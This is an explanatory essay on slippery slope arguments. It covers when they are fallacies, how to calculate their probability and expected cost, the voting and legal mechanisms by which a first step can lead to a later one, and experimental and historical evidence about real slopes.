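# Slippery slope arguments: when they are sound, when they are fallacies, and how they are used about AI regulation

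## What a slippery slope argument is and when it is a fallacy

Someone who makes a slippery slope argument opposes a first step, often one that looks harmless or even welcome, because they think it makes a worse decision or outcome more likely later. People argue this way about euthanasia, gun registration, free speech, genetic medicine and, more recently, rules for artificial intelligence. Logic textbooks usually list the argument as a fallacy, or common error of reasoning. Many philosophers, lawyers and psychologists think this is too hasty, and that the argument's strength depends on how the first step would lead to the last and how likely that is.

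Van der Burg (1993), in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, gives the example of a man who gets up at 7.30 every morning but would like to stay in bed until 7.40, just today. He reasons that if he breaks his rule once, he will break it again and end up rising later and later, so he had better get up now. The ten extra minutes are the first step (A), and the habit of rising far too late is the feared outcome (B). The steps in between are getting up at 7.50, 8.00 and so on. The driver is whatever leads from each step to the next, which in this case is his weak will.

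He doesn't object to the ten minutes themselves. Whether his argument is good depends on whether he is the sort of man who cannot break a rule just once. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette makes the same point with two cases in *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005). In the first, a counsellor tells a recovering alcoholic not to take even one drink at an office party, and the advice is sound because she knows what a single drink has done to him before. In the second, an adviser tells two devoted parents not to go out to dinner, because one evening of self-indulgence will lead to another until they mortgage the children's education for a cruise round the world. Both pieces of advice have the same form, but only the counsellor has evidence that the first step will lead to the others.

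### From the wedge to the textbook

The British logician Alfred Sidgwick described the argument in 1910 as the "thin edge of the wedge", the objection that if we once begin on a certain course, "there is no knowing where we shall be able to stop" with any show of consistency. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, whose work is the starting point for much of the later debate, reports in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015) that he knew of no earlier definition in a book on informal logic. The argument is also named after the camel that gets its nose into the tent, the dam that bursts, and the row of dominoes, which President Eisenhower made famous in 1954 when he warned that communism would spread from Indochina to its neighbours. These images differ in whether anyone can stop the process once it has begun, since dominoes fall automatically but the owner of the tent can still push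 the camel out.

Monroe Beardsley's 1966 logic textbook classed the slippery slope as an informal fallacy, as did other textbooks, although Beardsley conceded in a later edition that some slippery slope arguments are good. Walton searched Google's scanned books for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" and found no uses in 1960, a few by 1980, and then a tenfold increase that peaked in the 1990s. Datasets for testing language models still class the argument as a fallacy. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list it among ten fallacies in *Truth or Sophistry?*, and *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) uses an older dataset's definition, in which the chain becomes less probable with every step. Such datasets rarely include sound arguments of the same form. For *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), annotators checked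 183 items from the non-fallacious part of four datasets and found only three that had a fallacy's form without its fault.

### Broad and narrow definitions

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which one decision (A), which you may well like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make another (B), which you oppose. The definition doesn't require a long chain, small steps or a catastrophe. B need not even be likely, as long as A makes it more likely. Volokh notes in *Slippery Slope June*, a series on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy drawn from the article, that A can do this in many different ways. Rizzo and Whitman (2003) similarly argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that accepting one argument makes the next more likely, but not certain, to win.

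LaFollette thinks Volokh's definition is too broad, because it seems to include every argument from bad consequences. He requires a series of small steps, each analogous to the last. His complaint is somewhat overstated, because Volokh's B has to be a decision by other people. The psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford contrast two reasons for keeping cannabis illegal: that more people would get lung disease, and that attitudes to harder drugs would soften until heroin became legal too. Volokh's definition covers only the second, since lung disease is not a decision. Van der Burg draws nearly the same boundary. He requires a series of similar actions by the same person, group or institution. If a factory dumps toxic waste in a stream and the poison reaches fish and drinking water, he counts that as one action with a long chain of effects, not a slippery slope.

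Walton's definitions are narrower. His book of 1992 sorted slope arguments into four types by what carries them forward:

- In the causal type, one event brings about the next.
- In the precedent type, an exception made in one case obliges people, on pain of inconsistency, to make it in the next similar case. When the US Supreme Court in 1989 protected a man who had burned an American flag, Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this might also forbid burning state flags, the presidential seal or the Constitution, and how a court would choose among them.
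- The vagueness type relies on a term with no sharp edge. One more day of pregnancy never seems to turn a foetus into a person, so it looks as if no day can be the limit.
- The combined or "full" type puts these together and adds a climate of public opinion that eases each step, as when acceptance of voluntary euthanasia is said to prepare people for killing without consent.

Walton thought arguments of these types can shift the burden of proof but do not usually settle a debate. *Critical Notice of Douglas Walton's Slippery Slope Arguments* (Peña, 1993) describes how the critic gives grounds to presume that A will create pressure for further steps, and the proponent must then identify a good stopping point. On this view, a speaker commits a fallacy only by presenting the warning as conclusive and so closing the discussion. Van der Burg objected that such a lenient definition makes it almost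 trivially true that few slope arguments are fallacies, and that anyone who commits one can restate the argument more modestly. He wanted to know when a slope argument is plausible, which requires either analyzing the concepts involved or estimating probabilities.

A different criticism concerned the sorting itself. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford pointed out that the 1992 book gave four types and no common core, and the legal scholar Eric Lode had already denied that slope arguments share a single form. Walton's paper of 2015 was an attempt to supply one. He built it around a father who tries to talk his daughter out of accepting heroin at a party, and it has six premises:

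1. An agent is considering a first action.
2. That action would lead to a second, the second to a third, and so on to a last one.
3. Somewhere along the sequence lies a grey zone, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends.
4. The agent can stop at will until she reaches some point inside the grey zone.
5. Past that point she has lost control and must go on to the end.
6. The end is a catastrophe.

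The conclusion is that she should not take the first action. In the heroin case, pleasure drives the early steps and withdrawal symptoms the later ones. Some users become addicted quickly and others keep control for a long time, so the daughter cannot plan to stop just short of the danger. She will believe she can stop whenever she likes, but this will be true only at first.

Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, replies that this scheme fits drug addiction but leaves out many arguments commonly called slippery slopes. An addict stops acting on reasons, but a parliament that permits small genetic changes in embryos can still think about whether to permit larger ones. Most slippery slope arguments in public debate also don't assume that the first steps are safe. Opponents of abortion or same-sex marriage usually locate the danger in the first step and argue that accepting the principle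 behind it leaves no defence against the rest.

Hinton's own scheme is based on that idea. Proposal A breaks a principle that people have so far accepted. They need that principle to argue against later proposals, the last of which is clearly undesirable, so they should reject A. The scheme is useful for finding the weak step in an argument. One example is the claim that same-sex marriage opens the way to marriage with children, siblings or animals. Same-sex marriage did break the old rule that marriage joins a man and a woman, but the other prohibitions never depended on that rule. A man may not marry his sister, even though she is a woman.

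Hinton's definition, though precise, also excludes many slippery slope arguments. He classes slopes that depend on material cause and effect as ordinary arguments from consequences, yet Jefferson (2014) writes in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that slopes based on an empirical prediction are the most common kind. Requiring a grey zone or a broken principle does little to help someone who has to vote on A. If registering guns would make a later ban more likely, anyone who opposes the ban has a reason to oppose registration, whether or not either feature is present. Volokh's definition is therefore better for making decisions.

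### Why a blurred boundary proves little

The grey zone has an ancient relative. Tradition credits the Greek philosopher Eubulides with the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Take one grain from a heap of sand and a heap remains. Take another, and the same holds, because a single grain is too small to make the difference. Repeat this often enough and one grain is left, which by the same reasoning ought still to be a heap. Jefferson sets out the version that turns up in moral debate:

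> A is acceptable.
> If any case in the series from A to B is acceptable, so is the next one.
> B is the last case in the series.
> Therefore B is acceptable.

Opponents of A argue backwards through the series, from the wrongness of B to the wrongness of A. The argument works equally well in the other direction, which suggests that it is flawed. Walton showed that each side in the abortion debate can use it against the other. The same reasoning would also prove that a bald man has a full head of hair. The mistake is to infer from "no single step makes a clear difference" that "all the steps together make none". A blurred boundary shows at most that people will have to settle some of the cases in the middle a little arbitrarily. In Jefferson's example, a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but nobody infers from this that driving at 30 is as dangerous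 as driving at 90.

Lines of this sort do produce odd results at the edges. Peña mentions that a well-informed seventeen-year-old may not vote, while an eighteen-year-old who neither knows nor cares about politics may. He proposes drawing fewer lines. For instance, a fine can rise with the driver's speed, and where the law can grade its response like this, the exact position of any boundary matters less.

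In his essay "Which Slopes Are Slippery?", the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two objections that are often made together. One is that the slope leads to something horrible, and the other is that any line drawn on it would be arbitrary. The example of a speed limit answers the second objection, because there can be excellent reasons to set a limit near 30 and none to prefer 30 to 31. It doesn't answer the first, which depends on whether people will in fact go on to the horrible result. We can't infer that from the lack of a sharp boundary alone.

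A sorites argument may still be part of the evidence. LaFollette, following Lode, notes that people tend to treat neighbouring cases alike even when logic lets them draw a distinction. Williams borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Han van Meegeren forged Vermeers, and experts accepted them although they grew steadily worse. The experts compared each new picture with a group of "Vermeers" that already contained the earlier forgeries. It became obvious how awful the latest ones were only when someone removed all the van Meegerens from the group. The sorites fails as a proof that the first and last pictures are equally good, but it describes fairly well how the experts came to accept the last one.

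### Working out the odds

A claim that people will slide down the slope is a claim about probability. Suppose that A leads to B through five steps, and that each step is 80% likely once the one before has happened. Although each step is likely, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps, it falls to about 11%. A long, detailed story of how things will go wrong is therefore less probable than it sounds, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

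Multiplying the steps' probabilities this way can also underestimate the chance of reaching B. If one determined lobby is pushing for all five steps, its success with the first is evidence that it will succeed with the others. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other four then has a 95% chance, the chance of all five is about 65%. The 33% figure also covers only one path from A to B. If a second, independent path has a 20% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.67 × 0.8), or about 46%. Several separate paths raise the total even when each is unlikely, and a critic who shows that one step won't happen has ruled out only the path that depends on it.

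None of these figures is yet the one that should decide the matter, since B might come about without A. What counts against A is the difference it makes:

> expected cost of the slope = (chance of B with A − chance of B without A) × loss if B happens

Suppose B has a 5% chance of happening without A and a 15% chance with it, and B would be a loss of 100, in the same units as the benefits of A. A then adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so it is worth doing only if its benefits exceed 10. The objection that B will probably never happen is true in both cases but doesn't refute the argument. A high probability of B doesn't by itself prove much against A either. If B has a 60% chance without A and a 62% chance with it, A adds an expected loss of only 2.

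Refusing A can also make a bad outcome more likely. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh raises the case of a slope that seems slippery both ways. If refusing A adds four percentage points to the chance of another outcome just as bad as B, refusing has an expected harm of 4, and the net expected harm of accepting A drops from 10 to 6.

The size of the loss is also open to dispute, and slope arguments have their worst record on this point. LaFollette quotes an American preacher who in 1846 opposed freeing slaves because black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. The preacher was right that small changes would lead to large ones, but wrong to count the result as a loss. In other arguments, B is so terrible that any risk of it seems to rule out A. If the loss is 10,000, raising its probability by a tenth of a percentage point adds 10 to the expected loss, and nobody can estimate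 so small a rise with confidence. LaFollette answers that the horror of B should not count against A until there is some evidence of a connection between them. For example, a nuclear meltdown would be terrible, but that is no reason to stop educating the poor, because there is no evidence that educating them would lead to one.

One common test for the slippery slope fallacy comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a regulated discussion. *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live* (Stancu, 2024) explains that, under the theory's rules, a speaker commits the fallacy by predicting a bad consequence without giving any further reason for the prediction. Walton discusses a case of it. In 2015 Britain allowed doctors to create babies with genetic material from three people, to prevent a class of inherited and often fatal diseases. Critics called this the first step on the road to "designer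 babies", but they named no steps in between. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. That reply was not much better, because it refutes the claim that designer babies must follow but not the claim that they have become more likely.

### Can people tell good slopes from bad ones?

The legal philosopher David Enoch accepted that some slippery slope arguments are strong, but he still thought people should stop using them. His objection, published in 2001, is itself a slippery slope argument. He reasoned that good slope arguments are good because people are bad at keeping distinctions in mind, so once they accept A, they lose sight of how it differs from B. But such people will also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones. If they allow themselves to use the good ones, they will end up using the bad ones too, so they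 should use none.

Corner and Hahn replied that Enoch's objection fails on both conceptual and empirical grounds. One conceptual problem is that Enoch's premise covers only the slopes on which judgement grows blurred, while Jefferson points out that slippage can arise solely from people's existing preferences, without any confusion. The objection is also itself a slippery slope argument, and it is awkward to ask people to accept it on its merits while telling them that they cannot judge the merits of such arguments.

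Corner, Hahn and Oaksford concluded from their experiments that people distinguish likely slippery slopes from unlikely ones, and find a slippery slope argument more convincing the more similar its first step and final outcome seem. Jefferson accepts this finding but cautions that how similar two things seem depends on a person's values. Someone who regards same-sex marriage as deeply unnatural may sincerely think it is only a short step from there to marriage between species, and will then misjudge what other people are likely to do.

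## How a first step can make a later one more likely

To predict what other people will do after A, we need to know what A changes for them. For instance, A may set a precedent for judges or make a policy cheaper to carry out. These mechanisms differ in how they work and in what can stop them, so anyone who makes a slippery slope argument should say which one they mean.

### Precedents and the reasons behind them

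The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote about slopes in court in "Slippery Slopes" (1985), which Volokh calls the leading law review article on the subject. Schauer called A the "instant case" and B the "danger case". *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, by the philosopher David Mayo, explains that Schauer reserved the term "slippery slope" for arguments which admit that A is harmless in itself and that B differs from it in a way we can state. Without such a difference, the fault lies in the first ruling. Suppose a court lets the government ban the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because publication would endanger the public. That reason already covers articles that argue against wearing seat belts or motorcycle helmets, so the ruling is too broad from the start, and no further step is needed to reach those articles.

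Schauer argued that later judges may ignore a distinction that is clear today, mainly because the person who applies a principle is often not the person who formulated it. A later judge may not grasp the distinction, or the wording of the first ruling may be too imprecise to convey it. Even the same judge may have weaker moments, and Schauer compared such judges to people who keep no cigarettes in the house because they are giving up smoking.

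A slide can also happen when every judge reasons carefully. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, imagines two judges who accept each other's decisions as precedent. Anna decides the first case for A, on a principle that she reads as supporting A but not B. The second case goes to Bob, who would rather have left the law alone. He thinks Anna's principle is mistaken but is bound by it, and he reads it as supporting B as well. He therefore rules for B, which becomes law even though neither judge wanted it.

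Rizzo and Whitman generalize this in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. Decisions in law and politics usually need a justification, and once people have accepted one for A, anyone who wants B can use it too. In one of their examples, the village of Skokie, Illinois, banned the spread of material that incited racial or religious hatred and tried to stop Nazis from demonstrating in uniform. A federal appeals court struck the rule down. It reasoned that if the "psychic trauma" of Holocaust survivors could justify an exception to free speech, then so might anger, unrest or mere dispute, and nothing would remain of the First Amendment. Whether later judges would have gone that far depends on which cases they would have considered similar to Skokie's, so anyone making this argument needs to know both what the first ruling said and how judges think about free speech.

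Pity can drive the same process. A judge may not want to enforce a contract against a well-meaning person who signed it without thinking. Judges also value their reputation for following precedent, so at first only the most soft-hearted will make an exception. But later judges can cite each exception, and gradually more of them make exceptions too. Rizzo and Whitman point out that most judges may end up thinking the courts are too lenient, yet still choose leniency in the case before them.

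A sharp line can stop a slide of this kind. Lister, following Schauer, gives the example of a court that accepts juries of six but not of five. The number is a little arbitrary, but nobody can mistake where the line is, and judges who agree that a line is needed have little reason to move it. Rizzo and Whitman are less confident, because a sharp rule may settle individual cases and still give way when someone proposes to change the rule itself.

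Schauer thought that people often exaggerate slippery slopes. The blog The Incidental Economist, citing his article, gives the example that a government could in theory set income tax at 100% but has no incentive to.

### When A pays for part of B

Schauer held that every slippery slope depends on either imprecise language or limited understanding. Volokh disagrees, and his best counterexample is about street cameras. Under A, a city puts video cameras on its street lamps and the police reuse the tapes every day. Under B, the police also archive the tapes and run face-recognition software on them, which would make it much easier to track the government's enemies. Volokh supposes that voters divide as follows, and that 30% of those who like either kind of camera nevertheless think it costs too much:

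| What voters would like if money were no object | Share of voters | Share also willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | – |
| Cameras without face recognition (A) | 20% | 14% |
| Cameras with face recognition (B) | 60% | 42% |

A proposal to go straight to B gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for cameras alone (A) passes with 56%, made up of that 42% and the 14% who want cameras and nothing more. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition. The cameras are already on the lamps, so the 18% who liked B but objected to the cost now vote for it, and it passes with 60%. No voter has changed their mind about surveillance, but the 14% who gave A its majority have ended up with the outcome they like least.

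This is a cost-lowering slope, and it depends on enough people wanting B if it were cheaper. In the example, a majority supports B in principle from the start, and only the price prevents it. If most voters would reject face recognition even if it were free, paying for the cameras won't lead to it. The example also exaggerates the effect of A if cameras are about to become cheap anyway, because the 18% might then support B whether or not the city had installed any.

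A first step can also make a later one easier in ways that don't involve money. Gun registration lets the police know whose homes to search if a later law bans guns. It could also remove a legal obstacle. The US Constitution forbids the police to search every home for guns, but a record that a particular person owns one might be enough for a warrant. A first step can also provide experience. Officials who have run a small school voucher scheme know better how to run a large one, and voters who doubted their competence may stop objecting. But if the small scheme goes badly, voters become more sceptical of the large one.

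Sometimes A instead raises the benefit of B. Rizzo and Whitman mention the argument that if taxpayers fund everyone's healthcare, they will have a reason to regulate what other people eat. They don't say whether they find it persuasive. Its strength depends on whether voters think about other people's diets in terms of their own tax bills.

### Why the middle may not hold

The voters who switch sides over the cameras have multi-peaked preferences. They would most like to have no cameras, because of the expense, but if the city is going to spend the money, they want the most surveillance it can buy. They like A, the middle option, least. On a graph with the three options in order, their preferences have a peak at each end.

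Without such voters, and as long as opinions stay fixed, A does not lead to B. Volokh shows this with a city in which 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition (A) and 30% want cameras with it (B). Voters at either extreme prefer A to the opposite extreme. The moderates and the supporters of B vote for the cameras, which pass with 70%. When someone then proposes adding face recognition, the moderates join those who wanted no cameras, and 70% vote against it. Moderates in a city like this can support A without worrying that it will lead to B. Elsewhere, they need to estimate how many of B's present opponents would switch sides once A was in place.

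A first step can lead voters to support a later one out of fairness, as well as to save money. Some voters oppose public funding for private schools, but would think it unfair to fund secular private schools and leave out religious ones. Once the state has introduced vouchers for secular private schools, these voters will support including religious ones too.

Others switch because they dislike seeing people break the law. Volokh supposes that marijuana is legal, that A is a ban which the police enforce lightly, and that B is a ban with intrusive searches and harsh penalties. Changing the law takes 55% of the vote, to allow for the various obstacles that real legislation faces. His voters fall into six groups:

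| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Light ban | Strict ban | 10% |
| Legal | Strict ban | Light ban | 20% |
| Light ban | Legal | Strict ban | 20% |
| Light ban | Strict ban | Legal | 10% |
| Strict ban | Legal | Light ban | 10% |
| Strict ban | Light ban | Legal | 30% |

While marijuana is legal, a proposal for a strict ban fails because only 50% of voters prefer it to legal marijuana. But 60% prefer a light ban to legal marijuana, so a light ban passes. 60% then prefer a strict ban to the light one, so that passes too. They include the 20% in the second row, who would rather have no ban but think that an unenforced law teaches people to ignore laws in general. The voters can't then go back to legal marijuana, because only 50% prefer it to a strict ban.

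In an enforcement-need slope, people evade a rule, and their evasion can lead to support for stricter ones. This may have happened to William Howard Taft, the former US president. He opposed Prohibition before it came in, partly because he expected it to be difficult or impossible to enforce, but afterwards he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it. If a ban makes law-abiding dealers quit and criminals take over the trade, voters will also have less sympathy for the typical dealer and be more willing to punish him harshly. But evasion doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Open violation of Prohibition eventually persuaded many Americans to support its repeal.

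The result also depends heavily on the numbers, which Volokh chose to show that a slide is possible, not that it is common. Suppose we swap the sizes of two groups, so that the second row has 10% of the voters and the fourth has 20%. A strict ban would now beat legal marijuana with 60% of the vote. But if the voters adopt a light ban first, only 50% will want to replace it with a strict one, so the light ban stays. Here A prevents B, because people in the fourth row would accept a strict ban over no ban but would not replace a light ban with a strict one.

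### Changed minds and changed majorities

A can also change what people value or believe, though the slides described so far did not need this to happen. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh writes that people often infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound, and may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. If the government requires gun owners to register, for example, people may start to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants and can withdraw. The effect depends on why people think the law exists, so voters who see registration only as a way to trace stolen guns have learned nothing from it that supports a ban.

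A first step can also make later ones more likely because people tolerate small changes. Busy people reasonably ignore a minor new rule, and those who object risk looking petty or extreme, so a series of minor rules can add up to something that most of them would have fought. Courts can move in a similar way, because legal rules are often vague at the edges and each new case may extend them slightly. Somebody has to add up the steps, and Volokh thinks this is one function of groups such as the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union. These groups sound like extremists as a result, because they have to object to steps that look trivial.

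A may also change who has power. If registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against a ban. Or a victory on registration may create political momentum that helps the winners persuade legislators to go further. Volokh lists all these ways registration might lead to confiscation, but finds only two fairly plausible: that it would make the searches cheaper, and that it would make them legal. An opponent of registration who relies on changed attitudes or momentum therefore needs further evidence that they would lead to confiscation.

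### When voters learn from A

People may change their opinions because they learn something true. Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt (2025), in *The Politics of the Slippery Slope*, model voters who differ in income and in how much they know. Poorer voters want more public spending than richer ones, and many people underrate what public programmes would do for them. In *The Slippery Slope*, a summary of the paper, they explain how a moderate reform can correct this misjudgement. For example, someone who gets health insurance under the Affordable Care Act may find it more valuable than he expected and then support a more ambitious reform.

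Here B may well be an improvement, because the voters who now support it know more about such programmes than they did when they opposed it. Richer voters may still lose from B, which gives them a reason to resist A, but it would be awkward for them to argue that other voters should reject A because those voters would like it. Lister makes a similar objection to slope arguments in general. If we refuse A for fear of learning the wrong lesson, we also give up the chance to learn the right one. But experience can mislead when a programme's benefits arrive years before the bills, because the programme will look better than it is.

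If some voters in the model foresee this process, they may vote strategically. Wealthy voters who know the programme's real value may support a weaker version, so that the public has less reason to demand more. Voters who wrongly think the programme is worthless may push for an exaggerated version, expecting it to disappoint people and be repealed as a result. If there are enough strategic voters of both kinds, there may be no policy that a stable majority will support.

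### Stopping later, or making sure of it now

A common reply to all slippery slope arguments is that we can stop later. Van der Burg argued in 1991 that people who trust their democracy's checks and balances can expect to correct things later, so they need not stop yet. Volokh answers that this "we" is not the same group of people each time. The voters who want cameras without face recognition may be quite sure they would stop at A, but they won't be the ones to decide, because 60% of their fellow voters want to go further. Rizzo and Whitman add that even people who are free to refuse B may find it harder to refuse once A has made B cheaper or more useful.

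The reply is stronger when people can do something now to make stopping likely. Doing so would also help the supporters of A. If the 14% of voters who want only basic cameras foresee what will happen and vote no, the cameras get 42% and fail, although 56% of voters would have been glad to pay for them. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency" and suggests several ways to avoid it.

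A constitutional limit can make people more willing to accept a first step. If the right to own guns allowed registration but ruled out a total ban, gun owners who trusted the courts could support registration with less fear that it would lead to a ban. Volokh warns that such a right could start a slippery slope of its own if judges and voters came to take it so seriously that they rejected registration as well.

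Another is to choose equipment that is unsuitable for B. A city could buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software, so that moving to B would be expensive again, at least until the cameras needed replacing.

Supporters of A can also offer a package deal. Volokh wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and readers pointed out that drivers might escape the fines by wearing hats and sunglasses. That would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Volokh wouldn't mind this, but he suggests that the law permitting the cameras could reassure people who would by expressly ruling out fines for other people's driving. A later legislature could repeal that clause, but might be embarrassed to do so. Where the worry is momentum, a compromise that gives each side something prevents either from looking like the clear winner.

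A could also make B less likely, which would give someone who opposes B a reason to support A. Gun registration might alarm gun owners so much that they organize and defeat every later proposal, or it might work so badly that voters lose interest in gun control. Volokh notes that opposing A could also make B more likely, if voters see the opponents of a modest measure as obstinate and react against them.

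## What experiments and legal records show about real slopes

Volokh's mechanisms explain how a first step could lead to a later one, but not how often this happens. Psychologists have studied which slippery slope arguments convince people, but a convincing argument can still predict something that never happens. Other researchers have looked for actual slopes in people's behaviour and in the history of particular laws.

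### Which arguments people find convincing

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave 60 psychology students four short arguments to rate from 0 to 10. One opposed legalising voluntary euthanasia. Depending on the version, the feared outcome was that "medical murder" would increase or that other patients would come to feel their lives were less worthwhile. In some versions, the British Medical Association had also warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write, which made the feared outcome seem likely. In others, it said only that most hospital patients were unconcerned.

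The students found the arguments more convincing when B was more probable and when it was worse, as they should under the expected-cost calculation. If they had multiplied B's probability by how bad it was, probability should also have mattered more when B was worse. The experiment found no significant sign of this, though the researchers attribute this to the small sample and say later work did find the effect.

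Their second experiment tested whether a slope could arise from the way people classify things. Another 60 students read about Finnish land that qualified for protection if it had an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Sites with 224 and 259 species had qualified, while sites with 114 and 149 had not. Some students learned that a site with 194 species had also qualified, and others that a site with 218 had. Thirty of the students then judged whether a site with 179 species should qualify. Of the 15 who had read about the site with 194, 11 said yes, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the site with 218. This is understandable, since 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

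The other 30 students rated a slippery slope argument about the same land. In it, a housing association didn't much mind if the first site was protected, but feared that the site with 179 species would be next. The students gave the argument an average rating of 4 when the first site had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They were more convinced in the version where other students really did extend the category. However, nobody had told the students where the line was. A rule requiring 190 species would have excluded the site with 179 in both versions, and laws often set such thresholds.

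Slippery slope arguments are more convincing when the two ends of the slope are similar. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, suggested that this is because people are then more likely to put both ends in the same category. People who were more confident of that classification also tended to find the argument stronger. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, found that students on average put the chance of the predicted outcome at 18% in general and 25% if the first step was taken. They could therefore think that the first step made the outcome more likely while still thinking the outcome unlikely.

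*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies of who accepts slippery slope arguments, with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Most of the studies asked people how logical they found arguments such as the warning that a baby who always gets his way by crying will end up in prison. Conservatives consistently gave higher ratings than liberals, with a modest average correlation of 0.24. People with extreme views did not differ consistently from moderates. The researchers also used ChatGPT to score Reddit comments from 0 to 2 for slippery slope thinking, and the average was 0.47 in conservative communities and 0.40 in liberal ones.

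Intuitive thinking may explain part of the difference. In one experiment, researchers told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Conservatives who did this gave an average rating of 4.00 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.97 for other conservatives. Among liberals, the difference was 0.21. But the gap between the two effects was not statistically significant, so careful thought may have affected conservatives and liberals similarly.

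Participants also found the arguments more logical when they spelled out the steps. The claim that Dan would go broke if he spent an extra $5 today and $20 tomorrow seemed more logical to them than the claim that went straight from the extra $5 to going broke. Conservatives and liberals differed only over the version with the middle step. The extra step can't make the story more probable, but it gives the reader some idea of how Dan might go broke.

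Nearly all the arguments in these surveys were poor, and the researchers deliberately avoided political subjects. So we can't infer that conservatives are worse at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones, or that liberals would resist a bad argument for a cause they support.

### From small requests to large ones

The best-known experiments on real slopes tested whether people who grant a small favour become more likely to grant a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published them in 1966 in *Compliance without pressure* and called the effect "foot-in-the-door", after the salesman's technique. In the first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. About 53% agreed, compared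 with 22% of women who had received only the second request.

In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Only 17% of those who had not been approached before agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. The 76% figure counts people who had refused the tiny sign, so it isn't inflated by leaving out uncooperative people. When the first request had been about another subject, or had been to sign a petition, about 47% agreed.

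Later researchers have usually found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that even in the best conditions, the correlation between making a small request first and getting agreement to the large one was 0.17. This is roughly equivalent to the small request raising agreement from 41% to 58%. The technique also worked only when the request served a socially useful purpose. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, which repeated Freedman and Fraser's experiment, found an effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and no significant effect in either country in 2013.

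The results may be mixed partly because a second request can affect people in several ways. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed evidence that people who have agreed once may want to be consistent or may see themselves as helpful, but may also react against pressure. Anyone making a slope argument that relies on the foot-in-the-door effect would need to explain why consistency and self-image will outweigh the reaction against pressure.

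Even a strong effect on individuals would be weak evidence about legislatures. The person asked to accept the large sign is the same one who agreed to the small sign, and she has to answer a stranger on the spot. A legislature may consider a second bill years after the first, with new members and after a public debate in which organised opponents explain how the two bills differ. A legislature can also go from A to B without this effect, for example when A makes B cheaper but changes nobody's opinion, so the failed replications don't rule out slopes of that kind.

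Research on democratic backsliding, in which elected governments gradually adopt authoritarian practices, is closer to the politics that slope arguments usually concern. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that introduces a reform which could later help it violate the rule of law. Citizens must decide whether to replace the government without knowing whether it intends to use the reform that way. A new retirement age for judges, for example, might be meant to modernise the courts or to fill them with loyalists. Citizens who firmly oppose authoritarian rule may therefore keep supporting a government that is moving towards it.

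A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions. It is better evidence about voters than the garden-sign experiments, but it measured survey answers and can't show how many ambiguous reforms end in authoritarian rule. It still weakens the reply that citizens can always stop later, because they may not recognise when they need to.

### The slopes that nobody remembers

Volokh opens *Slippery Slope Arguments*, the last part of his blog series, with two newspaper reports from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, when the regional health commission was concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines, its vice chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

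Her prediction was wrong, but that doesn't prove action on the machines led to the ban. Attitudes to smoking were hardening across the United States in those years, and the commission might have passed the ban anyway. The case shows that an official's denial is poor evidence that a slope isn't there. She may have been sincere in 1993 and still have had no control over what the commission would want seven years later.

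The case is also memorable because the feared outcome happened. People rarely write about a town that restricted cigarette machines and then did nothing more. Suppose that 100 towns restrict the machines and 40 of them later ban smoking in bars. Anyone who looks only at those 40 will see many apparent slippery slopes. But if 35 out of 100 similar towns without restrictions also ban smoking in bars, the restrictions appear to have raised the chance of a ban by only five percentage points. Even that estimate may be too high, since towns that dislike smoking are more likely to adopt both policies.

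A fair test therefore has to count four groups of towns: those that took the first step and then the second, those that took only the first, those that took only the second, and those that took neither. Few people who argue about slippery slopes count all four.

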